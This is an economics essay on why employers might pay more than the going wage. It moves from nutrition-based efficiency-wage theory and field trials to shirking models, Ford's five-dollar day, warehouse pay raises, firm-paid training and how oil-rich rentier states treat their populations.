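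The shape of the curve also affects how hard people work. Bliss and Stern concluded that, over a wide range, each extra task probably takes about the same amount of extra food. If the first 2,600 Calories a day maintain the body, a moderately active man on 3,000 eats 7.5 Calories for each one he spends on work. A very active farmworker on 3,500 eats 3.9, and a rickshaw puller on 4,000 eats 2.9. An employer who pays for the food therefore saves money by having a few people do as much work as they can stand.

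Bliss and Stern saw signs of this on slave plantations in the American South, where a controversial estimate put the average diet at 4,185 Calories a day in 1860. The average for the whole American population in 1879 was 3,741. The historians who made the estimate also described the labour as extraordinarily intense, so an owner could feed people well and overwork them for the same reason.

The theory fits heavy manual work best. A night-watchman may be more alert after a good dinner, but Bliss and Stern expected a much larger effect on someone shifting earth for a dam. They also did not accept that food always adds to labour power in the same way, whatever other inputs the employer uses. They thought this assumption might be acceptable for "relatively backward agriculture" but not believable for highly automated production.

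### People too poor to hire

A labourer with a small plot of land can live partly off the plot, so the same wage buys the employer a stronger worker. Suppose employers compete for labour and the going price for a unit of work is 3, perhaps because the soil is poor or a machine can do the work at that price. A labourer with no land costs at least 4 per unit at any wage, so nobody hires one. The table applies the same curve to people with different incomes from land.

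| Daily income from land | Wage | Total to live on | Work delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no job | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no job | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 3 |

People who own nothing are too expensive for employers to feed well enough to make them fit for work, though they are naturally as capable as anyone else. Those who survive do so by begging, gleaning or relying on relatives.

Moving some land can increase the total amount of work. Take two people, one with 4 from land and the other with none. The owner delivers 3 units of work and the other delivers nothing. If each has 2 instead, both are fit for work and together they deliver 4 units. Their combined income rises from 13 to 16, although the former owner is worse off. (The extra work would lower its price a little, but both stay employable as long as a unit sells for more than about 2.83.)

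In a poorer place, the same reform can leave fewer people able to work. If one person gets 2 from land and the other gets nothing, the owner can work, but if they get 1 each, neither can. Dasgupta compares this to two people adrift in a boat with enough food for one. If they share it equally, they both die, so he suggests tossing a coin for it.

So redistribution raises output only in some economies. Dasgupta and Ray (1987), in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment*, show that if an economy's total assets are neither large nor small, certain transfers from rich to poor increase output and reduce both unemployment and undernourishment. An earlier version, *Inequality, Malnutrition and Unemployment* (Dasgupta and Ray, 1985), concluded that equality and higher output need not conflict in such economies. But no single employer has a reason to pay for such transfers, just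 as no single factory owner had a reason to pay for schools.

Land protects its owner less when there is only one employer. Bliss and Stern compare this case to a prison camp that feeds prisoners in order to get work from them. The camp is not allowed to confiscate food parcels from home, but it can cut the rations of any prisoner who receives one. A single landlord can likewise reduce smallholders' wages by about the value of what they grow. Smallholders still have an advantage over the landless, because the landlord hires them first.

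People might escape this poverty over time by saving, or fall deeper into it by selling land to eat. Ray and Streufert (1987), in *On the Perpetuation of Unemployment, Undernourishment and Inequitable Land Ownership*, built a model in which people buy and sell land and their strength depends on what they ate in the past. With a moderate amount of land, the same economy can settle into full employment or lasting unemployment, depending on who owned the land at the start. Competition does not correct the unemployment.

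A small gift of land doesn't help much either. In one version of the model, jobless people who receive a little land gradually use it up and end up where they began. Land reform has to exceed a minimum size to reduce unemployment. Ray and Streufert (1990), in *Dynamic Equilibria with Unemployment Due to Undernourishment*, left open how large that minimum is. They also admitted that one simplification was unattractive. In the model, a person either works a full day at a fixed pace or not at all, but real undernourished people work shorter hours or more slowly. If part-time work were available, fewer people might be shut out of work completely.

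### Trials of food, iron and sleep

People who earn more can also buy more food, so a link between eating and output doesn't prove that food raises output. In Guatemala, the nutritionist Fernando Viteri and colleagues dealt with this by giving extra food to sugar-cane cutters in one community but not in another 2 km away. The first group got a sweet drink twice a day that provided 650 Calories. The second got a drink with the same vitamins and few calories.

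The cutters with the sugary drink ate about 300 Calories a day less at home, so their total daily intake rose by only about 350. They still tended to work harder and produce more than the others, according to Bliss and Stern's provisional results. But with only two communities, any other difference between them could explain the result.

Another test used household data from farm families in Sierra Leone. It predicted how much people ate from food prices, the make-up of each family and its farm assets, and found that higher intake had a highly significant effect on farm productivity. Food prices are the most convincing of these predictors, because family size and farm assets could affect the harvest directly. The families worked for themselves and kept what they grew, so the finding supports the curve but doesn't show that an employer would pay for the food.

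Deolalikar (1988), in *Nutrition and Labor Productivity in Agriculture*, followed the same people in rural South India over time. Neither their wages nor their farms' output responded to changes in daily calories, but both responded strongly to weight-for-height, which reflects longer-term nutrition. The body seems to cope with short-term hunger much better than with years of it.

Iron is easier to study than calories because researchers can give one group tablets and the other a placebo. Too little iron reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, so people tire sooner. In the 1970s Samir Basta and colleagues tested this on an Indonesian rubber plantation. Anaemic tappers collected about a fifth less latex than healthy ones, but nearly caught up after 60 days of iron.

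Duncan Thomas and colleagues later ran a much larger trial in Central Java, where people took iron or a placebo every week for a year. Among self-employed men who had been short of iron, those who received it earned about a fifth more per hour. An employee on a fixed daily wage might increase his output just as much without being paid more.

In Chennai, Heather Schofield gave underweight cycle-rickshaw drivers an extra 700 Calories a day for five weeks. They did better on physical and mental tests, worked more and earned about 10 per cent more than drivers who didn't get the extra food. This is good evidence that some urban workers still eat too little to work at their best. But like the farmers in Sierra Leone, rickshaw drivers keep most of the extra money they make.

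A trial of longer sleep, published in 2021, had less encouraging results. Pedro Bessone and colleagues offered 452 adults in Chennai a month of data-entry work and studied how they slept. In the hot, noisy city, participants spent about eight hours a night in bed but slept for only five and a half. Eye shades, earplugs, advice and payments for sleeping more added about 27 minutes a night. The researchers found no improvement in productivity, mental performance or well-being.

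A short afternoon nap at the workplace did raise productivity and well-being, but people who napped earned less than those who worked through the break, because the nap took time away from work. An employer who cared only about the day's total output would have them work through it. Half an hour of broken sleep at home may help less than half an hour in a quiet room, so the trial doesn't show what longer and better sleep would do.

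### Who keeps the gain

The theory's biggest problem is that the employer who pays for better food may not get the benefit, especially where farmers hire people by the day. Bliss and Stern point out that muscle takes weeks or months to build, and by then the labourer may be working for someone else. The body also draws on its reserves when food is short, so an employer who underpays someone this week may see no difference in the work until next month. One woman in a 1962 study lost about a pound every weekday and regained it at weekends without noticing.

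Part of a raise also goes to the worker's family, and the employer gains nothing from a meal for a labourer's daughter. Employers can serve food at work instead, but the Guatemalan cutters ate less at home when they got free calories, and labourers elsewhere could do the same.

If employers understood this and wanted the gain, we would expect them to hire people for long periods. In the Indian village of Palanpur, where Bliss and Stern stayed in 1974–75, only one of 750 people had a permanent labouring contract. Bliss and Stern asked 30 farmers why they usually paid 4 rupees and a meal instead of 5 rupees. Most of those who gave a reason said that a labourer who ate in the field didn't waste time walking home. Only one added that the food might make the labourer work better.

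Indian wages didn't behave as the theory predicts either. If pay depended on workers' physical needs, landless labourers doing similar work should earn about the same everywhere. In the winter of 1974–75 they got 8 to 9 rupees a day in Punjab, 4 to 5 in Palanpur and 2 to 3 in Bihar. In Palanpur the price of wheat rose by 20 per cent between October and January while the daily wage fell from about 5 rupees to 4, so a day's pay bought less wheat. Supply and demand explains the fall well enough, because farmers had little work to offer in late winter.

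Other figures fit the theory better. In 1956–57, households of permanent labourers spent about 10 per cent more per person than those of casual labourers, as one would expect if long contracts make it worthwhile to feed workers. In 11 of 14 states, landless labourers earned more per day than smallholders. A single employer would choose this in the prison-camp example, but the theory predicts the opposite when employers compete. Bliss and Stern also suggest a simpler explanation, that farmers pay extra for people who are available whenever they want them.

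In 1996 Shankar Subramanian and Angus Deaton raised a more basic objection. Using data from the Indian state of Maharashtra, they calculated that the calories needed for a day's activity cost less than 5 per cent of a day's wage. If labourers can buy the energy to work with so little of their pay, it is hard to see how lack of food keeps anyone out of a job, or why an employer would be afraid to cut wages.

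The calculation leaves out other people who live on the same wage, and someone without work has no wage to spend. It doesn't contradict the trials. Schofield's drivers worked more when they got extra food, even if they could have bought it themselves. But the calculation makes food an unlikely reason for wages to stay as high as they do.

Anand Swamy reached a similar conclusion in 1997. Using existing estimates of how strongly work responds to food, he calculated that if an Indian employer cut wages, the unit cost of labour would fall too. In the earlier table, such an employer is paying about 12, where a cut to 10 reduces the unit cost from 4.24 to 4.08. The employer must therefore have some reason other than nutrition for paying so much.

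A mine is more likely to gain from its workers' better health than a farmer who hires by the day, because miners stay for years and are costly to replace. Debswana, a diamond company in Botswana, began paying for its workers' HIV treatment in the early 2000s. James Habyarimana and colleagues found in its attendance records that sick workers' absences rose sharply in the year before treatment. Within six to twelve months of starting treatment, the workers were missing far fewer days, and the improvement lasted.

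Many of these workers would have died without treatment. Yet the researchers estimated that a typical African manufacturing firm would recover only about a tenth to a fifth of what it spent on the drugs. Debswana still paid for them. Its workers may have been harder to replace than those in an ordinary factory, and the government of Botswana owned half the company.

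## The 1980s and 1990s: why firms pay above the market wage and train their workers

From the late 1970s, economists worked out why an employer might pay more than it has to even when its workers already eat enough, as a bank's clerks do. They kept the central idea of the nutrition theory, that the work people do depends on what they earn, so a pay cut might cost an employer more than it saves. But they explained this link by goodwill, loyalty, the quality of applicants and the fear of losing a good job, rather than by food.

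### Goodwill, quits and better applicants

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1982 that part of a wage is a gift. The firm pays more than it needs to, and in return workers do more than the minimum needed to keep their jobs. His main example came from a sociologist's study of young women who recorded customers' payments at an American utility company. The company required 300 entries an hour. The women averaged 353, although the faster ones earned no more than the slower ones. If Akerlof is right, a firm that cuts pay to the minimum should expect its workers to do only what is required. The effect of high pay may also fade, because workers can come to see it as what they deserve.

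Higher pay also gives people a reason to stay. Suppose replacing a clerk costs £2,000 and half the clerks leave each year, so the firm spends £1,000 a year per job on replacements. If a raise of £500 a year cuts departures to a fifth, the firm saves £600 on replacements and gains £100 overall. If a replacement costs only £1,000, the same raise saves £300 and the firm loses £200.

A firm that can't tell good applicants from bad ones may pay more to attract the good ones, who can earn more elsewhere. Suppose everyone who applies for a packing job at £10 an hour packs 20 boxes an hour, while at £12 half the applicants pack 30. If the firm hires at random at £12, its workers pack an average of 25 boxes an hour, and its labour cost per box falls from 50p to 48p. The higher wage hasn't made anyone healthier or more skilled, though. The fast packers would otherwise have worked for another firm,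 and if every firm paid £12, none would attract better applicants than the rest.

### Pay that makes dismissal costly

The most influential explanation, from *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), is that firms pay more to give workers more to lose if they are fired. Employers can't watch everyone all the time, and workers would rather take it easy. If jobs are plentiful, a worker fired for idling can immediately find another at the same pay, so the threat of dismissal has no force. A firm can change this by paying more than its rivals. When all firms do this, none pays more than the others, but they hire fewer people at the higher wage. Losing a job then means a spell without work, so workers still have a reason to make an effort.

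The wage just high enough to keep workers from idling depends on several quantities. Let $w$ be the wage, $z$ a person's income while jobless, and $e$ the money that would make up for having to work hard. (In the nutrition theory, $e$ stood for the work delivered.) Four more quantities are yearly rates: $q$ is the rate at which employers catch idle workers, $a$ the rate at which jobless people find work, $b$ the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than idling, and $r$ the discount rate. $V_E$ is the value of having a job and $V_U$ the value of being jobless, both including everything the person expects in the future.

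A worker who idles saves $e$ a year but adds a yearly risk $q$ of losing the difference between the two values. Working is the better choice only if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

$$q(V_E - V_U) \ge e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_E - V_U \ge \frac{e}{q}$$

The next step is to find the wage that makes a job worth that much more than joblessness. A yearly return at rate $r$ on the value of each position equals the income from it, adjusted for the chance of moving to the other one:

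$$rV_E = w - e - b(V_E - V_U), \qquad rV_U = z + a(V_E - V_U)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$w = z + e + (a + b + r)(V_E - V_U)$$

Since $V_E - V_U$ has to be at least $e/q$, the wage must satisfy

$$w \ge z + e + \frac{e}{q}(a + b + r)$$

The first two terms are enough to make someone take the job, because they replace the income that person would get while jobless and make up for the effort of working. The third is extra pay, which the employer adds only because it can't see who is making that effort.

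For example, let $e = 10$, in thousands of pounds a year, with $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.15$ and $r = 0.05$. An employer takes two years on average to catch someone idling, and a jobless person takes 15 months on average to find work. The three rates in the bracket add up to 1, so the last term is $10/0.5 \times 1 = 20$. If jobless people get 10, the wage must be at least 40. An employer who could always see whether people were idling would need to pay only 20.

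### Other people's unemployment

When the number of jobless people is steady, as many people lose jobs as find them, so the unemployment rate is $b/(a+b)$. In the example, it is 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent. Only the speed at which jobless people find work varies in the table.

| Unemployment rate | Average time to find a job | Extra pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 61 |
| 10% | 9 months | 31 |
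| 16% | 15 months | 20 |
| 25% | 27 months | 13 |

As unemployment approaches zero, the extra pay needed to keep people working hard grows without limit, so no wage is high enough at full employment. Employers pay the extra 20 so that workers have something to lose if dismissed, and dismissal is a loss only because 16 per cent of people have no job. Those people would work for less than 40, but no employer will hire them for less, because anyone on lower pay would have less to lose by idling.

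In the same formula, each extra pound of income that jobless people receive raises the wage an employer has to pay by a pound. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that firms in the model therefore offer the smallest unemployment benefits the law allows, even if workers are very afraid of losing their income. So an employer can have a reason to pay its own staff well and also to prefer that people without work have little income.

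As a result, some jobs worth doing don't exist. The firm must pay 40 for an extra worker, although 10 would be enough to compensate the worker for the effort. Taxing profits to subsidise wages would raise employment and output, but if the owners and the workers are different people, the owners would lose. Owners in the nineteenth-century model could gain from a school tax, but here they have no such reason to agree to a tax on profits.

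Instead of paying extra, employers could require a deposit that workers lose if caught idling. But poor workers can't afford one, and a dishonest employer could keep the money by making a false accusation. Skilled workers often have a reputation to protect or would lose a lot by changing jobs, so they may need less of a threat to keep them working. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected their explanation to matter most in lower-paid manual jobs. They also expected firms to pay more extra where an idle worker can do more damage, for instance by breaking a machine.

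### Ford's five-dollar day

In January 1914 Henry Ford's car company raised minimum pay for most of its workers from about $2.34 to $5 a day and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. Ford later called this "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". In *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, Raff and Summers (1986) used the company's archives to see whether he was right.

Ford had trouble keeping workers. New single-purpose machines and the first moving assembly lines had reduced most jobs to a few movements that a man could learn in minutes and had to repeat all day. In 1913 the company hired 50,448 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370 per cent, when 200 per cent was common in Detroit. Most of those who left that March simply stopped coming to work.

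| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Share of workers absent on 6 October | 10% | 2.5% | – |
| Net income, $ million | 27.1 | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Price of a Model T | $600 | $550 | $490 |

In 1914 Ford made 15 per cent more cars a day with about 14 per cent fewer workers, working shorter hours. Raff and Summers estimated that output per hour of labour rose by 40 to 70 per cent. But pay had roughly doubled, so a unit of work probably cost more than before. Ford's personnel manager, John Lee, calculated that the pay plan raised wages by 105 per cent and labour costs by 35 per cent. The labour cost of a Model T chassis rose from $17.03 in December 1913 to $24.39 a year later, partly because Ford was making more of the parts in-house.

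Ford's raise was larger than the one that would have minimised the unit cost of effective labour. It could still have been profitable, because one slow or missing man on an assembly line holds up the others and leaves expensive equipment idle. Raff and Summers thought that the company's profits came mainly from keeping work flowing through the plant, and that absent or uncooperative workers were therefore unusually costly.

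Other things changed around the time of the raise. The company was still installing assembly lines. In October 1913 it had already raised pay by 15 per cent, simplified its pay scales and taken away foremen's power to fire people at will. A recession made workers keener to keep their jobs, which may account for up to half of the fall in turnover.

None of the standard explanations fits the case very well. Ford didn't want more skilled applicants, since his engineers were removing the need for skill. Fewer departures saved only a little money. Allowing for the recession, the chance that a man would leave on a given day fell by about half a percentage point. Raff and Summers put the cost of breaking in a new man at a week's pay, or $30, so the saving was about 16 cents per worker a day, or about 6 per cent of the cost of the raise. They add that frequent departures probably disrupted production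 in ways this figure doesn't include. Higher pay was also less necessary to prevent idling, because a foreman can easily see who is absent, and an assembly line makes it easier to see who is slow.

Goodwill could still explain the raise, and so could fear of what workers might do together. Men who agree to work slowly can do more damage than any one of them alone, so Ford may in effect have been bargaining with its whole workforce. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff later rejected efficiency-wage theories as an implausible explanation. If he is right, Ford's workers owed their pay partly to their power to stop production, which is a different protection from being more productive when paid more.

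Within days of the announcement, about 12,000 men gathered at the factory gates in freezing weather, and the police turned a fire hose on them. The company later refused to hire anyone who hadn't lived in Detroit for six months. The men already working inside could see from the crowd how easily Ford could replace them.

To receive the full five dollars, workers also needed the company's Sociological Department to approve their way of life, and about 150 of its inspectors visited them at home. A man could lose the extra pay for gambling, heavy drinking, untidiness, eating unwholesome food or failing to save. He could get all the withheld money back only if he complied within thirty days. The company left out women and most men under 22 because, it reasoned, they did not usually support families, and it soon added a six-month qualifying period. By mid-1916, according to Lee, 90 per cent of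 workers qualified.

Some of this may have improved people's health, since the inspectors also promoted clean, airy and uncrowded homes. The clearest case of welfare raising output at Ford came before the raise and involved a single worker. When a drop-hammer operator's output suddenly fell, the company found that he was worrying about his sick wife and her medical bills. It paid his debts, and his output recovered.

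### Raises in American warehouses

A firm usually raises pay because something else is changing, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the raise itself. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, found a better test at a large, unnamed American company. During the pandemic, its head office set a minimum base wage of $15 an hour for all staff. About half the company's warehouses already paid that much. The others had to raise base pay by $0.50 to $2 an hour, and local managers had no say. The researchers could therefore compare warehouses that got large raises, small raises and none.

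A raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5 per cent, cut monthly departures from 8.4 workers per hundred to 4.3. Unexcused absence fell by nearly a fifth. Each worker moved 5.7 per cent more boxes an hour (7.19, up from 6.80), so the labour cost of a box stayed at about $2.65. In the nutrition theory, the efficiency wage is the point where 1 per cent more pay brings 1 per cent more work, and these warehouses were almost exactly at that point. Because fewer people also left, the company probably lost nothing by paying more.

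The estimated effect on departures is more certain than the effect on boxes per hour. When Emanuel and Harrington reassigned the raises among the warehouses at random, they got an effect on output at least as large as the original estimate about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for departures. But an earlier raise at a single warehouse, before the pandemic, also suggests that higher pay increases output. Pay there went from $16 to $18 an hour, and the number of boxes per hour rose by 16 per cent.

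Some of the improvement came from the same people behaving differently. About half of the fall in absence remained when the researchers followed individual workers over time, and the rest came largely from more reliable people joining and staying. The split was similar among about 93,000 warehouse workers in a separate staffing agency's records. Jobs that paid $1 an hour more were more likely to end in an "excellent" rating, and about half of that difference remained when the researchers compared the same person in different jobs. Emanuel and Harrington also estimate that about a quarter of the gain in boxes came from people staying longer and getting better at the work.

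There was no sign that the extra output harmed workers' health. Injuries seem to have fallen slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small rise. In the warehouses with detailed records, more than half of the gain in output came from workers spending more time moving boxes, perhaps because they had fewer newcomers to train and less disorder to clear up. Workers were also much more likely to recommend the company to a friend.

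Higher pay raised output most where there were many other warehouse jobs nearby. Workers who can quickly find another job have little to fear from losing this one, unless it pays better than the others. Where jobs are scarce, people try to keep them even when the pay is poor, so the employer gains less from a raise. The company therefore had the least reason to pay well where workers had the fewest alternatives.

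If the raise paid for itself, the company could have given it earlier. Emanuel and Harrington suggest a lot depends on whether managers notice the link between pay and output. A manager sees the wage bill every month but has no record of the boxes a better-paid team would have moved.

The warehouse results also come from a company that raised its pay while others nearby did not. A minimum-wage rise increases pay at other employers too, and the studies of such rises that Emanuel and Harrington review have more mixed results. Tomato pickers in Florida became more productive, but strawberry pickers in California became less productive. Tea pickers in India became much more productive for a short time. Extra sales by staff at an American department-store chain covered much, but not all, of the cost of their higher pay.

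### More work without better lives

An employer can get more effort from workers by supervising them better instead of paying them more. In the earlier example, suppose better supervision doubles $q$, so that the firm catches an idle worker in one year on average instead of two. If unemployment stays the same, the extra pay falls from 20 to 10 and the wage from 40 to 30. People work as hard as before and earn a quarter less. The firm will choose the better supervision if it costs less than 10 per worker. In one version of their model, Shapiro and Stiglitz find that firms supervise more than is good for society, and that a tax on supervision would help.

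Ford used both methods. Between 1913 and 1915, the same period as the raise, he greatly increased the number of supervisors per worker. He also got much of the extra output by making people work faster. Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the pay, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines."

Wage records don't show how tired workers are. Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic who left Dodge for Ford, went back because he was too exhausted after work to read anything serious or go to a concert. Most Ford workers stayed, which suggests they thought the job was worth it, but Madison had another good job waiting and an unskilled immigrant in a recession probably did not. Employers also have little reason to care about harm that takes years to appear. If lifting heavy boxes ruins someone's back after ten years, and the typical worker leaves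 after one, most of the harm will fall on somebody other than the employer.

### Who pays for training

Firms also gain more from training workers who stay longer. Becker distinguished specific skills, such as knowing the faults of one factory's machines, from general skills that other employers value just as highly. A firm can recover the cost of specific training because rivals won't pay extra for it. But it gains nothing from general training once rivals bid for the worker, so Becker expected workers to pay for general training themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learned.

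Yet many firms pay for general skills. German companies teach apprentices trades that their competitors could use, and often spend more on apprentices than their work brings in. In the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained how this can be profitable. Workers need time to find another job, and a new employer can't easily tell how good they are. A skill may therefore raise a worker's output by £5,000 a year but the wage by only £2,000, which leaves £3,000 a year for the firm that paid for the training.

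Acemoglu and Pischke tested their argument about hidden ability on young Germans who left the firms that had trained them. Normally, other employers may suspect that a firm has let its weaker apprentices go, and offer low pay to anyone who leaves. They have no reason to suspect this when a man leaves because the army drafted him. Acemoglu and Pischke found that drafted men later earned more than those who had stayed with their training firms, as one would expect if the firms were paying those who stayed less than they were worth.

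A minimum wage can encourage training in such a market. Suppose a firm can pay £3 an hour less than a worker produces. An untrained worker who produces £14 gets £11, and a trained one who produces £17 gets £14, so the firm makes £3 either way and has no reason to train anyone. A minimum wage of £13 cuts its profit on the untrained worker to £1 but leaves its profit on the trained one at £3, so training is now worth £2 an hour to the firm. In Becker's account, a minimum wage discourages training because it stops trainees from paying for their courses through low wages. Acemoglu and Pischke studied American minimum-wage rises of the late 1980s and early 1990s and found no evidence that they reduced training and little evidence that they increased it.

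How long the worker stays matters as much as the yearly gain. Suppose training costs £10,000, the firm captures £3,000 a year, the discount rate is 5 per cent and 10 per cent of trained workers quit each year. If the training is worth $V$ to the firm, a 5 per cent return on $V$ must equal the yearly gain minus the expected loss from quitting:

$$0.05V = 3{,}000 - 0.10V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{3{,}000}{0.05 + 0.10} = 20{,}000$$

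The training is worth £20,000, twice its cost, so the firm pays for it. Any other risk of the job ending would add to the 10 per cent and reduce the value in the same way. The next table keeps the £3,000 and the discount rate and changes only how fast people leave, using turnover at Ford's factory and the American warehouses as examples.

| Yearly rate of leaving | Value of the training to the firm |
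|---|---|
| 10% | £20,000 |
| 25% | £10,000 |
| 54% (Ford, 1914) | £5,100 |
| 132% (the warehouses, on average) | £2,200 |
| 370% (Ford, 1913) | £800 |

With a departure rate of 25 per cent, the firm only just breaks even on a £10,000 course. At the warehouses' rate, it would pay for a few days of instruction at most. A raise that cuts departures from 25 to 10 per cent doubles the value of training, so a firm may have a reason to offer both the raise and the training. A similar point appears in one of the warehouse company's internal memos: when fewer people leave, supervisors can spend more time improving the skills of those who stay.

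Acemoglu and Pischke showed that the same economy can settle into either of two patterns. Where people change jobs often, employers don't think badly of applicants who have left another firm, so they offer them good pay. A worker's current firm has to match those offers, so it keeps little of the gain from training and provides little. Where few people leave, employers are suspicious of those who do and offer them less, so firms keep more of the gain and train more. These workers get more training partly because they can't easily take their skills elsewhere. If they could, they would earn more from the same skills but would probably have to pay for the training themselves.

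## 1995 to 2026: studies of people whose work the state does not need

A government that sells oil can pay its bills even if most of its people produce very little. In economics, rent is what a resource earns above the cost of extracting it, and a rentier state is funded mainly by rent instead of taxes on its people's work. If rulers look after people only because their work is useful, people in rentier states should fare badly.

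In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported that countries rich in natural resources tended to grow more slowly than others. Many studies of this "resource curse" followed, and researchers now also use the term for dictatorship, corruption and poor public services. In *Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development* (2000), Gylfason calculated that income per head in OPEC, a group of oil exporters, fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1965 and 1998, while in low- and middle-income countries as a whole it rose by 2.2 per cent a year. But slow growth doesn't show how rulers treat people, because oil exports can push up a country's currency until its factories can't sell abroad, even under a government that means well.

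### Neglecting people or buying their consent

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, try to reconcile two opposite predictions that scholars have made about rentier states. One is that rulers will neglect their people. The school place in the earlier example returned £15,000 to a state that taxed earnings at 30 per cent, but it would return only £2,500 at 5 per cent, which may not cover its cost. Educated people may also organise against the ruler.

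The other prediction is that rulers will spend the oil money on free schools, hospitals and government jobs to keep people quiet. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers do this when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow them, and otherwise mostly keep the money. Rulers without oil may face the same threat, but can't easily pay for both soldiers and schools.

Suppose, for illustration, that public services cost 20 a year and a ruler wants to keep as much income as possible after allowing for the risk of losing power.

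| | Ruler's income | Risk of overthrow without services | Risk with services | Expected income without services | Expected income with services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil state, little unrest | 100 | 10% | 5% | 90 | 76 |
| Oil state, serious revolt | 100 | 40% | 10% | 60 | 72 |
| Poor state, serious revolt | 30 | 40% | 10% | 18 | 9 |

Only the oil-rich ruler who faces a serious revolt gains by paying for services. People's productivity doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

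### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and in each country a ruler who took power in that decade stayed there throughout the period. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89. (Eibl and Hertog call the second figure infant mortality. If it covers only the first year of life, the gap is even wider.)

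The comparison is imperfect because Oman had far longer to build clinics and train nurses. It began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea produced little until the mid-1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had had oil money for about fifteen years, and its children were still dying at a higher rate than children in the region as a whole, where most countries were much poorer.

Oman's history is better evidence, because its government changed course within a few years. Sultan Said refused to share the new oil income. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become a Marxist movement seeking to take over the whole country, and its followers complained of poverty amid growing oil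 wealth. In 1970 a second group attacked targets in the north. Said's son Qaboos then overthrew him with British help.

Within days of taking power, the new sultan, Qaboos, ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil let Qaboos pay for both services and soldiers. By 1975 it had raised total spending to more than 500 million rials, and he spent 45 per cent of that on defence and security.

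Oil alone doesn't explain these services, because Said had oil money too. But the coup changed the ruler as well as the policy, and Qaboos had complained about his father's neglect before he took power. British advisers had also wanted more development for years. Eibl and Hertog reply that Qaboos kept asking for new projects after the British protectorate ended in 1971, and that other Gulf monarchies expanded services after unrest, including some with no colonial presence or palace coup.

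By 1976 the government had defeated the rebels, but it kept providing the services. Rulers may find it risky to withdraw what people have come to expect. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite Oman as a warning about AI and claim that most of its citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is very hard to reconcile with Oman's low child mortality.

### Revolts in other countries

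Eibl and Hertog tested whether other rulers behaved like Qaboos, using expert ratings of how seriously mass movements had threatened governments around the world since 1950. For each country that came under serious threat, they built a comparison group of unthreatened countries, weighted so that its combined path before the threat was similar to that country's. They measured how far the threatened country diverged from the comparison group over the next fifteen years. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a year from oil.

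The table gives the effect on secondary-school enrolment from *From Rents to Welfare*, in percentage points, with the number of threatened countries in brackets.

| | Movement seeks to take over the government | Movement seeks to break away |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich countries | +15.0 (9) | +0.4 (4) |
| Other countries | −0.5 (13) | −5.5 (6) |

Eibl and Hertog expected separatists to have less effect, because a region that wants independence won't give it up for a better national school system. In oil-rich countries where a movement tried to take over the government, access to health care and good schooling also became more equal, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. But equality in education rose more in oil-rich countries with separatists, which doesn't fit the theory.

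Nine countries is a small sample, and the result holds only for left-wing movements, though there were too few movements of other kinds to say much about them. Poor services can cause revolts, so the threatened countries may have differed from the start. Matching their earlier paths only partly deals with this. Eibl and Hertog also didn't test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil do. So the study supports the idea that fear makes rulers generous, but provides less evidence about what happens without it.

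Fear also made rulers more violent. Repression increased in every group of countries after a threat appeared, so the same person might gain access to a new clinic and also face a greater risk of arrest.

### When voters come before oil

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. By then it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and working courts. The government takes about 80 per cent of the oil rent and invests it abroad so that later generations can share it. Gylfason reports that the proportion of young Norwegians in higher education rose from 26 per cent in 1980 to 62 per cent in 1997. Because voters could remove the government, it shared the money without a rebel army having to force it.

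Norway's government still gains from a productive population, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue and most of the rest depends in some way on people who work and spend. Norway therefore doesn't test what happens when a state has no use for its people's work. Botswana, which depends largely on diamonds, has also held regular elections since independence and is among the world's biggest spenders on education relative to income.

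Votes can't protect people if oil money prevents democracy from developing. Many researchers had concluded that it does, because oil-rich countries are more often dictatorships. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that the same countries might have been dictatorships without oil. They compared each country with its own past, going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and could keep far more of the money. If so, a study that averages over two centuries could miss it.

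### Resource income, schools and health

Most early evidence on schooling came from comparing countries at a single point in time. Gylfason measured resource wealth as natural capital's share of national wealth, which also includes machinery, buildings and people's skills. Across 90 countries, those with a share 18 percentage points higher tended to spend less on public education, by 1 per cent of national income. Across 91 countries, those with a share 5 points higher tended to have secondary enrolment about 9 points lower. Adjusting for countries' incomes in 1965 shrinks the enrolment gap by about half.

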